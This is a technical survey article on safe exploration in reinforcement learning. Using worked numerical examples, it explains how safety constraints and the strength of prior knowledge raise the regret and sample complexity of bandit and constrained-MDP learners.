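# What caution costs in learning speed when little is known about the hazards

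## Hazards, priors and how learning speed is measured

Safe exploration is the study of how a system can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm while it learns. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering work on it because they want robots, vehicles and industrial controllers to keep improving after they leave the laboratory. This is difficult because a learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it or a similar one, and a learner that must avoid harm may have to avoid those same actions.

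An early research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The book represents a *prior*, which is whatever the learner knows or assumes before its first trial. The tiger represents a *hazard*, which is an action, state or setting whose harm exceeds the permitted limit. Without any prior, the problem has no solution. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle called Heaven or Hell, in which one action brings unlimited reward and another brings unlimited loss, and the learner can only guess which is which.

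Declining to act does not help, because the learner never observes what the action would have done. Organisational researchers call this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains, one very bad experience stops the learner from trying again, so it never has the experiences that might have corrected its belief.

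### Regret, sample complexity and confidence bounds

Much of the work on safe exploration uses reinforcement learning. The learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the result) and repeats, often many thousands of times. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the learner improves its policy as results come in.

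Learning speed has two common measures. *Regret* is the total reward lost, over all trials, compared with always using the best permitted policy. *Sample complexity* is the number of trials the learner needs to find a policy within a stated distance of the best one. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration guided by uncertainty, compares the two, counting sample complexity as the number of trials on which the shortfall in reward exceeds a tolerance ε. The two measures can rank learners differently. If one learner loses 1 unit of reward on each of its first 100 trials and nothing afterwards, and another loses 0.05 on every trial indefinitely, their sample complexities at a tolerance of 0.1 are 100 and 0, but their regrets over 10,000 trials are 100 and 500. Which of them learned faster depends on whether mistakes made during learning have real consequences.

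A learner loses some reward while learning even when it is free to try anything. With S states, A actions and T trials, the best regret that any method can guarantee grows roughly with √(SAT), and the best sample complexity for a tolerance ε grows roughly with SA/ε². Quadrupling the trials therefore doubles the regret, and halving the tolerance quadruples the trials needed. The *cost of caution* is the extra trials needed, or the further reward lost, because the learner must respect a safety constraint.

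Regret is measured against the best permitted policy, since the best policy overall may be dangerous. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) both compare the learner with the best safe policy. By this measure, a driverless car incurs no regret by stopping at red lights, even if running them would get it there sooner. Wendl and colleagues also note that a learner with full knowledge of its environment would have no regret, so regret in this sense measures what the learner loses by not knowing its environment.

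The learner needs to know how far off its estimates could be. A confidence interval gives lower and upper bounds that contain the true value with a stated probability, and it narrows as trials accumulate. *Optimism* means judging an uncertain option by the good end of its plausible range, so that the learner tries it. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains why this works for ordinary rewards. An option has a high upper bound either because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly explored it, and in both cases it is worth trying.

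*Pessimism* means judging an uncertain option by the bad end of its range. Suppose an action has caused no harm in ten trials. Its true chance of harm could still plausibly be as high as 26%. An optimist treats the action as harmless and keeps trying it. A pessimist who accepts at most a 1% chance of harm stops, so the range stays as wide as it was. Further trials would correct the optimist's mistake, but a pessimist who was wrong to stop may never find out. This is why caution slows learning, and the effect is strongest at the start, when every range is wide.

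Practical methods therefore combine optimism and pessimism. Wendl and colleagues' learner plans optimistically, but it switches to a conservative policy whenever the harm so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come, would reach the limit. Its progress depends on enlarging the *safe set*, the actions or policies that it can currently certify as safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that with optimism about reward alone, the safe set may never grow enough to include the best policy.

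### Three promises under one name

"Safe learning" can mean that the final policy is safe. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate algorithms that aim for the required safety only after the policy converges from algorithms that guarantee it during training too. A safe final policy may be enough for a robot that learns entirely in simulation.

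It can also mean that few violations occur during learning, where a *violation* is a trial, or an amount of harm, beyond the permitted limit. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) expresses this as a budget of failures. The budget may be fairly large if a failure is only the crash of a computationally demanding simulation, and the learner has to stop once the budget is used up.

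Totals of this kind can hide unsafe rounds. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the known guarantees for a leading family of methods let a safe round cancel an unsafe one. If the limit is 10 units of harm per round, a round with 18 and a round with 2 average exactly 10, so the total shows no excess even though the first round exceeded the limit by 8. Such a guarantee protects only the final policy. Müller and colleagues proved that a method of the same family can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds even when safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones, though this still allows some violations along the way.

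The strictest guarantee is a failure budget of zero, meaning that no violation ever occurs during learning. Even this can allow some harm, depending on how a violation is defined. Wendl and colleagues require every episode, from the first, to respect the limit, but they use a constrained Markov decision process, a model that limits *expected* harm, and their guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. A policy can respect an expected limit of one collision per thousand journeys and still collide on the next journey. Wachi and colleagues contrast such limits on averages with limits that must hold with probability one, which usually increase safety and reduce reward.

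### What a learner can know beforehand

The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) traces every safety guarantee back to assumptions in the problem statement. These assumptions take several forms and serve different purposes.

A *baseline policy* is a policy that the learner knows in advance is acceptable and can return to. It gives the learner a place to start but little information about the surroundings. Its value depends on its *safety margin*, which is how far below the harm limit it stays, because the learner can use that slack for experiments. Liaw and Plaut observe that guarantees that rely on such a baseline typically worsen as the margin shrinks, in inverse proportion to it.

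A smoothness bound lets the learner use what it knows about one setting to judge others nearby. Suppose a machine scores 10 on a safety scale at its present setting, the minimum safe score is 4, and the score changes by at most 2 for each unit the setting moves. The learner then knows, without testing them, that all settings within 3 units are safe.

A simulator is a prior if it comes with a bound on the gap between simulated and real behaviour. The learner can then look for a policy that is safe in every world consistent with that bound. Recorded data can also serve as a prior. The learner fits a model to the data and penalises policies that stray outside it. *Offline learning*, or training on recorded data without new trials, poses no risk during training, as Wachi and colleagues point out, but it needs enough data. A prior can also be a probability distribution over how dangerous an action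 is.

Any of these can be weak or wrong. A *weak prior* slows learning because it leaves many actions impossible to certify as safe before the learner tries them. In the machine example, an engineer who can vouch only for a change of at most 6 per unit may move the setting by 1 unit instead of 3. If the engineer assumes a change of at most 1 when the truth is 2, the engineer will certify settings up to 6 units away, where the real score could be −2, and learning will look fast until something breaks.

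Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found both problems in a popular family of tuning algorithms whose safety depends on an assumed limit to how complicated the unknown function can be. In numerical experiments, an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. Choosing a very generous limit doesn't solve this, because the algorithm can then get stuck, according to the longer study *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a valid limit from the usual engineering knowledge.

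### What a prior is worth in trials

Suppose a learner must be 95% sure that an action's chance of harm is below 1%, and it has seen no harm in n independent trials. How large must n be?

The prior for x, the unknown chance of harm, is Beta(1, b), a member of the Beta family of probability distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is b(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. With b = 1 the density is flat, so every value of x is equally likely. Larger values of b put more of the probability near zero. The probability that x exceeds 1% is 0.99ᵇ.

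A trial is harmless with probability 1 − x, so n harmless trials multiply the prior density by (1 − x)ⁿ. The result is proportional to (1 − x)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹, so the posterior is Beta(1, b + n). The probability that the risk exceeds 1% is then 0.99ᵇ⁺ⁿ, which falls below 5% once b + n reaches 299. A learner with the uniform prior, b = 1, therefore needs 298 harmless trials, while a learner with b = 200 needs 99.

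The prior enters the formula only through the sum b + n. A learner that starts from the uniform prior and makes 199 harmless trials holds the same beliefs as one that starts with b = 200. Medical statisticians use this equivalence to express a prior as an effective sample size. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses the convention that Beta(a, b) is worth a + b observations. The two priors are then worth 2 and 201 observations, and the difference is the 199 trials saved.

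Classical statistics, which uses no prior, gives nearly the same result as the uniform prior. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the "rule of 3" used by drug-safety specialists, which puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at about 3/n after n cases without an adverse event. A 1% limit therefore requires about 300 trials. The classical limit is interpreted differently, though. It means that an action with a risk above 1% would have had at most a 5% chance of causing no harm in that many trials.

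Under the uniform prior, a single harm raises the total number of trials needed for the same confidence from 298 to 472. Each trial also exposes the learner to the hazard, and if the true risk is exactly 1%, a run of 298 trials has a 95% chance of including at least one harm. A learner that is allowed a limited number of failures may be able to accept that risk. But a learner that may try only what it has already certified cannot begin unless b is at least 299, in which case it needs no trials.

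Suppose the prior is wrong and the action actually causes harm 2% of the time, twice the limit. The last column below gives the chance that it still produces the run of harmless outcomes the learner requires.

| Prior | Belief, before any trial, that the risk exceeds 1% | Harmless trials needed | Chance that a 2% action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 99% | 298 | 0.2% |
| Beta(1, 200) | 13% | 99 | 13.5% |
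| Beta(1, 299) | 5% | 0 | 100% |

Using the prior with b = 200 is equivalent to adding 199 harmless trials that never happened. The formula treats them the same as real ones, and the hazard is over fifty times as likely to be missed. More testing would eventually expose the error, but a strong prior is attractive mainly because it permits less testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for driverless cars. Serious failures are so rare that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed distribution, which may imply far more than the assessor knows. The paper's method takes a limited statement from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most cautious answer.

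Clinical researchers often discount outside evidence instead. Counting the 199 borrowed trials at half weight raises the number of new trials needed from 99 to 198 and cuts the chance that the 2% action passes from 13.5% to 1.8%. The right discount is hard to know. Weru and colleagues reviewed 37 mid-stage clinical trials that borrowed information, and found an explanation of how the discount was chosen in only a third of those that used a fixed one.

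### The cases

Real learners choose among many actions, and the outcome of one often carries information about others, so the cost of caution has to be studied through cases. The first is a website that may lose at most a tenth of its revenue, where the mathematics is simple enough to follow in full. Policies that unfold over many steps, under a limit on expected harm, introduce the safety margin, and the tuning of a robot's controller shows how a smoothness assumption is used. With a slippery bridge and a race car, researchers gave the same task weak and strong priors, which isolates the effect of the prior. Simulated robots, and learners that start from recorded data, extend the question to problems too large for most of the theorems. Other environments allow no recovery from a single mistake. Data-centre cooling and driverless taxis are commercial deployments, where companies set their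 own level of caution with money at stake. The taxi companies also had rivals moving at different speeds, so their record is direct evidence on whether competition drives out developers who explore slowly and safely.

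## A website that may lose at most a tenth of its revenue

The simplest learning problem that requires exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Its choices do not change the rewards available later, so it only has to learn each arm's average reward.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, added a limit on losses. Their example is Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a small reward whenever a visitor clicks on its landing page. The manager suspects that other pages would earn more, but the company needs cash and can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what the current page would have earned. The limit applies to the running total, so a single bad trial does little harm, but a long run of them could breach it.

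### The budget

The current page is the default, or baseline policy, and its average reward is μ₀. There are K alternative pages with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1, and the company may lose at most a fraction α of the default's revenue. After every trial t, the average rewards of the pages shown so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t, and the *budget* is the surplus over this floor.

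Suppose the default earns 0.5 per visitor and α is 0.1. The floor rises by 0.45 with each trial, so showing the default adds 0.05 to the budget, while showing a worthless page uses up 0.45. The company therefore has to show the default nine times before it can risk one trial of a page that might be worthless. If α is 0.01, the default adds only 0.005 and a worthless page uses up 0.495, so the company has to show the default 99 times first.

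Prior knowledge about the new page shortens the wait. If m is the lowest average reward the page could have, the company must first run ((1 − α)μ₀ − m)/(αμ₀) default trials, or none if m is above the floor.

| Guaranteed reward of the new page | Default trials needed, α = 0.1 | Default trials needed, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 9 |

The formula does not include the new page's true average. A page that earns 0.6 on average would add 0.15 to the budget the first time a visitor saw it. But a company that cannot rule out that the page earns zero must first show the default nine times, losing 0.1 each time, and all of that loss comes from its weak prior.

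### Saving first or saving as needed

Standard bandit methods have a worst-case bound R on their regret over T trials, which is of order √(KT) apart from logarithms. BudgetFirst, the naive method in the paper, shows only the default until the budget could absorb a loss of R, then runs a standard method without further checks. Each default trial adds αμ₀ to the budget, so saving up takes R/(αμ₀) trials, or 20R in the example. If the best page earns 0.6, each of these trials adds 0.1 to the regret, or 2R in all, and the standard method can add another R, for a total of 3R. With α = 0.01 the total can reach 21R. Caution multiplies the regret because the company saves up for all of R before it tries another page, and R grows with √T.

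Conservative UCB saves only when it has to. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".) On each trial the learner does the following:

1. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each page's average reward. The lower bound is never below zero, since no page has a negative average.
2. It takes the page with the highest upper bound as its candidate.
3. It works out a pessimistic budget, valuing every past trial, and the proposed one, at the lower bound of the page concerned.
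4. It shows the candidate if this budget is zero or more, and otherwise shows the default.

The learner picks a page using an optimistic estimate of its revenue, then shows it only if a pessimistic estimate keeps the total loss within the allowed tenth. The pessimistic estimate values past trials of a page at its current lower bound, so later evidence that raises the bound frees some of the loss budget reserved for those trials.

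This can take a long time. In the simpler of the paper's two formulas, the bounds are √(2 log(Ks³/δ)/s) above and below the observed average after s trials, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With four alternatives and δ = 0.0001, a page with an observed average of 0.4 needs about 350 trials before its lower bound rises above zero. Until then the learner must count each trial of that page as worthless, so at α = 0.1 it needs 3,150 trials of the default page to offset those 350. A guaranteed minimum of 0.4 would replace the zero in step 1 and reduce the 3,150 to 350.

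### What the theorem guarantees

Let Δᵢ be the amount by which page i falls short of the best page, let Δ₀ be the same for the default, and let L = 2 log(KT³/δ). The noise in the rewards must be no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB respects the floor after every trial and its regret is at most

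Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

The first sum covers the alternatives worse than the best page, and the second covers all K alternatives. In the worst case, the total is of order √(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The first sum is the ordinary loss from learning. The other two terms are the loss from caution, and they vanish if the default is already the best page. They are additive because each bad page can take only a limited amount out of the budget. After about 4L/Δᵢ² trials, a bad page's interval is too narrow for the page to look like the best one, so the learner stops choosing it. Dividing the most that the page can take by αμ₀ gives the number of default trials needed to replace that amount, which depends on T only through the logarithm in L.

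The paper's simulations use a default that earns 0.5 per trial, one alternative that earns 0.6 and three that earn 0.4. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the terms due to caution in the formula come to about 27,500 for 10,000 trials. A guarantee that large is useless, since a company that never experimented would lose only 1,000. For a million trials the terms come to about 37,500, against a loss of 100,000 for never experimenting. They grow by about 36% when the number of trials grows a hundredfold, whereas BudgetFirst's penalty would grow about tenfold. In the simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the same method without a floor.

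Could a cleverer method avoid the penalty? The paper's lower bound assumes normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and an algorithm whose expected total reward is at least (1 − α)μ₀T whatever the alternatives earn. For some set of alternatives, such an algorithm must have an expected regret of at least

max{K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(KT)/√(16e + 8)},

where e ≈ 2.718. The theorem requires μ₀ to be far enough from 0 and 1, meaning that min{μ₀, 1 − μ₀} ≥ max{1/(2√α), √(e + ½)} · √(K/T). Conservative UCB matches this bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor, so no method can remove the additive penalty in the worst case. The penalty does not always dominate, though. With four alternatives, a default of 0.5 and 10,000 trials, the term containing α is the larger of the two only when α is below about 0.6%.

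The lower bound assumes only that the company meets the floor at the last trial, so a company allowed to fall below it earlier would get no better worst-case guarantee, although it might do better in practice. In the paper's simulations, Unbalanced MOSS, a method that has to meet the floor only at the end, had low regret because it explored early, but it broke the floor in the early rounds.

If the company does not know how much its default page earns, the 6 in the theorem only becomes a 7. It matters much more whether a page's past rewards help predict its future ones. When an adversary may choose the alternatives' rewards afresh on every trial, the paper's penalty grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), which is 400 instead of 20 in the example. The paper leaves open whether this increase is due to the problem itself or to the method.

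### Limits that hold at every trial

A budget lets the learner take its losses all at once. After showing the default page to 900 visitors with α = 0.1, the company could show a worthless page to the next 100. That may be acceptable when the loss is money, but a doctor cannot offset harm to one patient with good results for the previous nine.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require that, with high probability, every trial has an expected reward above a fixed floor b. Each action is a list of numbers, such as the doses in a mixture of drugs. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights, so one trial gives information about many other actions. The learner knows in advance one action whose expected reward is at least b₀, which is above b.

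The learner explores by blending a share 1 − ρ of a mixture it trusts with a share ρ of a random one. The permitted ρ is proportional to b₀ − b. In the paper's simulation, b₀ is 2.24 and the floor b is 80% of that, which limits the random share to 22.4%. As its estimates improve, the learner starts from better mixtures. It switches to the apparently best one once it has gathered enough information and that mixture's lower bound is above the floor.

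The expected regret is at most of order √T log T. Even without a safety constraint, no method can beat order √T on linear bandits, so the constraint hardly changes the long-run growth rate. It adds regret mainly in the early trials. Khezeli and Bitar compared their method with one that enforces only a cumulative floor. Their method stayed above the per-trial floor at every trial in all 250 runs, but its regret grew faster at first. The other method fell below the per-trial floor early on.

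*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduced the number of trials spent near the baseline from order √T to order log T. Its floor is a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward, and its bound on the number of cautious trials grows as fast as 1/α⁴. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 could therefore multiply that bound by 10,000, whereas the penalty for a cumulative floor rises only tenfold.

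Part of the reason is that the information in each trial falls with the square of α, because the random share is proportional to α and the noise does not shrink with it. If the baseline is also nearly optimal, the gap between the best action and the floor is proportional to α too, so the learner needs more precise estimates before it can certify that action. These are upper bounds, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

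### When the best action lies on the limit

The best action is always well above a floor on reward, because it earns at least as much as the baseline. This is not guaranteed when the constraint is a ceiling on some other quantity. In a drug trial, for example, the most effective dose may be exactly the highest one that patients can tolerate.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies this case. Action x has expected loss θ·x, where θ is unknown, and the learner must keep θ·Bx at or below c on every trial. The learner knows B and c but observes only a noisy loss, not θ·Bx. The *safety gap* is c minus the value of θ·Bx at the best safe action.

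The learner begins with random actions from a small region that is safe for every θ up to an assumed size S. It then estimates θ, keeps only the actions that are safe for every plausible θ, and chooses optimistically among them. S is the learner's prior, and setting it too high slows learning. Doubling S halves the width of the starting region, so each trial gives a quarter as much information and the random phase needed for a given safety gap is roughly four times as long.

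If the gap is positive and known, a random phase of order log T is enough to bring the best action into the safe set, and regret is then of order √T log T. If the gap is zero, the learner can never fully certify the best action as safe. After N random trials its estimates are off by about 1/√N, so each remaining trial falls short of the best action by about that much. The total loss is roughly N + T/√N, which is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), and regret is then of order T^(2/3) log T. Over a million trials, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. If it is not known whether there is a gap, only the weaker guarantee holds, although the paper's heuristic for estimating the gap during learning did better in simulation.

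The later paper *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) shows that the learner needs no gap between the best action and the limit if it can measure the hazard. The learner receives a noisy reading of the constrained quantity after each trial. It picks the most promising direction, then scales the action back until it can certify that the action is safe. The regret bound is of order √T log T even when the best action lies on the limit, and it is inversely proportional to the limit b.

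| Source | Constraint on every trial | What the learner observes | Regret, in terms of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khezeli and Bitar | Reward above a floor that a known arm clears | Reward | √T log T |
| Amani and colleagues, known positive gap | Ceiling that the best action stays below | Loss only | √T log T |
| Amani and colleagues, no known gap | Ceiling that the best action may touch | Loss only | T^(2/3) log T |
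| Hutchinson and colleagues | Ceiling that the best action may touch | Reward and constrained quantity | √T log T |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that the extra loss comes from being unable to measure the constrained quantity. If the learner can measure it, every trial near the best action reduces the uncertainty that restricts its choices. A learner that sees only the loss can repeat an action many times and learn θ·x precisely but still know little about θ·Bx, so it may have to try poor actions just to locate the limit.

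That is a reason to suspect that the T^(2/3) rate is unavoidable, but it doesn't prove it. Amani and colleagues left open whether a better method exists, and the question still appears to be open. A year later, Moradipari and colleagues matched the √T result for a positive gap but left out the case of zero gap. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for limits that hold on every trial, but its learner chooses among separate options and observes the quantities being limited. One of the bound's two terms depends on how much worse the known safe strategy is than the best one, so in that problem a poor baseline increases regret whatever method the learner uses.

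### Finding the best action safely

Sometimes losses during the trial period do not matter as long as the final choice is good. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a telecommunications company looking for the best way to divide power among its base stations. The company can tolerate losses during the trial, but it must give its customers a minimum quality of service throughout. In such cases, the relevant measure is sample complexity.

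The learner can apply an action at partial strength, and it starts with one strength known to be safe for every action. It must first sample at that strength until it can determine how much it can safely increase the strength. These forced trials are the extra term in the sample complexity. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best action, and it also depends on how unsafe the best direction is.

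In an experiment with four actions, the safe method needed an average of 4,254 trials over ten runs, compared with 1,915 for the ordinary method. Each run included 800 trials of forced exploration. The safe method never chose an unsafe action, while 93.5% of the ordinary method's choices were unsafe. The most informative action was deliberately made hazardous, so the learner could safely use it at no more than half strength. Half the signal with the same noise gives a quarter of the information, so a slowdown of this size is unsurprising.

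At least part of this slowdown is unavoidable. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) gives a lower bound for a related problem, with one term for showing that an option is inferior and another for learning where its safety threshold lies. The bound holds even for a learner that may use any safe option without first verifying that it is safe. The full slowdown is probably greater, because such bounds count only the trials needed to verify the right answer, as *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out. A safe learner's progress also depends on the order in which it tests its options, and the paper conjectures that a bound that included this would be close to its own algorithm's performance.

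## Learning a policy under a limit on expected harm

When a robot crosses a warehouse, each move changes which moves and dangers come next. Such tasks are usually modeled as a constrained Markov decision process. The learner works in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, does harm between 0 and 1, and leads to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode among those whose expected total harm per episode is at most a limit τ. In the hardest version, the learner starts without knowing the probabilities, the rewards or the harms.

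Since the limit applies to an average, the best policy may choose between actions at random. Suppose the robot has a slow route with an expected reward of 5 and an expected harm of 1, and a fast route with a reward of 8 and a harm of 4. If τ is 2, it can take the fast route at random on a third of its trips, which brings the average harm to 2 and the average reward to 6. On the fast trips, the expected harm is still 4, twice the limit. Randomizing also helps a learner explore, because it can run an untrusted policy as long as it does so rarely enough.

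### Exploring from a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner that knows one safe policy and its expected harm c⁰, which is below τ. The safety margin is τ − c⁰. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, combines optimism about reward with pessimism about safety, as Conservative UCB does, but it cannot save up a budget because the limit applies to every episode separately. Before each episode it does the following:

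1. It estimates the rewards, the harms and the probabilities of reaching each next state from all earlier episodes.
2. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward and a penalty to each estimated harm. Both shrink with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state.
3. It computes the pessimistic harm of the known safe policy. If this is at or above the midpoint between c⁰ and τ, it runs the safe policy again.
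4. Otherwise it considers every policy whose pessimistic harm is at most τ, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The last step is a linear program (the "LP" in the name), because expected reward and expected harm are both weighted sums of the probabilities of taking each action in each state.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy has an expected harm above τ, and the regret over K episodes is at most of order

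H³/(τ − c⁰) · √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min{(τ − c⁰)², τ − c⁰},

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The second term is the loss during the start-up, when the learner only repeats the safe policy. This policy is already known to be safe, so the learner repeats it to collect data until its model of the warehouse is accurate enough to certify other policies close to the safe one. The model's error has to fall below half the margin, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. For margins below 1, halving the margin therefore quadruples the length of the start-up.

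The start-up can be very long. In one example, a warehouse has 10 locations, 4 moves and 10 steps per trip, the limit on expected harm is 2, and the safe route has an expected harm of 1. The penalty in step 2 is (1 + HS)√(Z/n) after n visits, where Z = log(16S²AHK/δ). For a billion trips and δ = 1%, Z is about 36. If the safe route passes through the same locations on every trip and the estimated harm is accurate, the learner needs about 150 million trips before it may try anything else. If the safe route had an expected harm of 1.9, the start-up would take about 15 billion trips, so the learner would never leave the known route in its billion trips.

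The penalty is this large because the proof allows for the largest plausible error in the probability of every next state at once. The calculation is a reason against using the algorithm with its published constants, but it does not show that a safe learner must wait so long.

The margin enters the first term of the bound for another reason. The best policy's expected harm may equal the limit, and the learner's pessimistic estimate overstates this harm by some amount u, so the learner cannot certify that policy. It can certify a blend that runs the best policy with probability at least m/(m + 2u), where m is the margin, and the safe policy otherwise. If u is 0.5, the learner can run the best policy in half of the episodes with a margin of 1, but in only 9% with a margin of 0.1.

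The blend falls short of the best policy by at most 2uH/m per episode. As data accumulate, u shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes, so the total loss grows roughly as √K/m. OptPess-LP enlarges its reward bonus to match this shortfall, so it keeps trying uncertain policies while it cannot yet use the best one.

### When a safe policy exists but the learner does not know it

A learner may know that a safe policy exists, and how much harm it does, without knowing the policy itself. An engineer might know that another company's robots cross a similar warehouse with an expected harm of 1, but not what route they take. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, covers this case.

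The learner subtracts a penalty for harm from each policy's optimistic reward estimate and runs the policy with the highest result. When the estimated harm exceeds the target, the penalty rises before the next episode. The target is stricter than the real limit by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. The learner may exceed the limit in early episodes. Later, the stricter target offsets the errors in its estimates, so the total excess harm stays below a fixed number however long the learner runs.

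That number may be large. Its main term is of order H⁵S³A/(τ − c⁰)², or 400 million units of harm for the warehouse with a margin of 1, before constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues also let episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it, so the early harm may be even greater.

The paper compares both algorithms with methods that permit violations, including OptCMDP by Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta. The table gives the leading terms for large K.

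| Method | Prior knowledge about safety | Regret | Total excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No known safe policy | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK) |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | A safe policy exists, with harm c⁰ | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) | Below a fixed number |
| OptPess-LP | One safe policy and its harm c⁰ | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) | Zero |

The regret bound for either of the other two methods is H/(τ − c⁰) times the bound for OptCMDP. For the warehouse, this factor is 10 with a margin of 1 and 100 with a margin of 0.1. Regret grows with √K for all three methods, so the extra loss is a constant factor rather than a slower rate of learning.

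Knowing which policy is safe removes the violations but does not improve the regret bound. A larger margin below the limit does lower the bound, so an engineer who wants faster learning should look for a baseline that stays far below the limit, even if it earns little reward. But these are upper bounds, and the true gap between the methods could be smaller.

### The price of a safe final policy

Only a lower bound can show how much of the slowdown is unavoidable. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) worked out how many samples are enough to learn a constrained policy, but they knew of no lower bound for such problems.

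Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared two requirements for the policy a learner finally returns. Their learner uses a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it tries, so it can do no harm while learning. Both requirements let the final policy fall short of the best reward by up to ε. *Relaxed feasibility* also lets it violate the safety limit by up to ε, while *strict feasibility* allows no violation.

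The difficulty of the strict version depends on ζ, the margin of the safest possible policy. The baseline policy, which the learner already knows, has margin τ − c⁰. A better baseline can raise that margin to at most ζ, but no prior knowledge can change ζ, because it is a property of the task.

Vaswani and colleagues discount each later step by a factor γ instead of fixing the number of steps, so rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, the same as learning with no constraint. Strict feasibility takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and the paper's lower bound has the same form. The proof of the lower bound uses a family of tasks that differ only in how likely one action is to leave the learner where it is. A learner needs that many samples to tell which task it faces, and if it guesses wrong, its policy either breaks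 the limit or earns too little.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study a learner that has no simulator and must reach each state by acting, in episodes of H steps. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. They point out that the earlier lower bound still applies, because anyone with a simulator could use it to imitate a learner without one.

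Dividing the second number by the first gives H²/ζ², up to logarithms. For the warehouse, with ε = 1, the orders of magnitude are:

| Requirement for the final policy | Margin ζ | Episodes | Compared with relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May exceed the limit by up to 1 | Any | 40,000 | 1 |
| Must respect the limit | 1 | 4 million | 100 |
| Must respect the limit | 0.1 | 400 million | 10,000 |

The ratio arises because a learner that must respect the limit exactly, but has imperfect estimates, has to aim below the limit by some amount Δ, which reduces its reward. Replacing a share Δ/ζ of the best policy with the safest policy lowers the harm by at least Δ. Since no policy earns more than H, this loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward. To keep that loss within ε/2, the learner must choose Δ no larger than ζε/(2H). It then has to estimate harm to within Δ instead of ε, and the number of samples needed grows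 with the inverse square of the allowed error.

In the warehouse, Δ is 0.05 for a margin of 1 and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1. The learner needs most of its trials to measure harm precisely enough to work close to the limit, and only a small fraction to find out which routes earn more.

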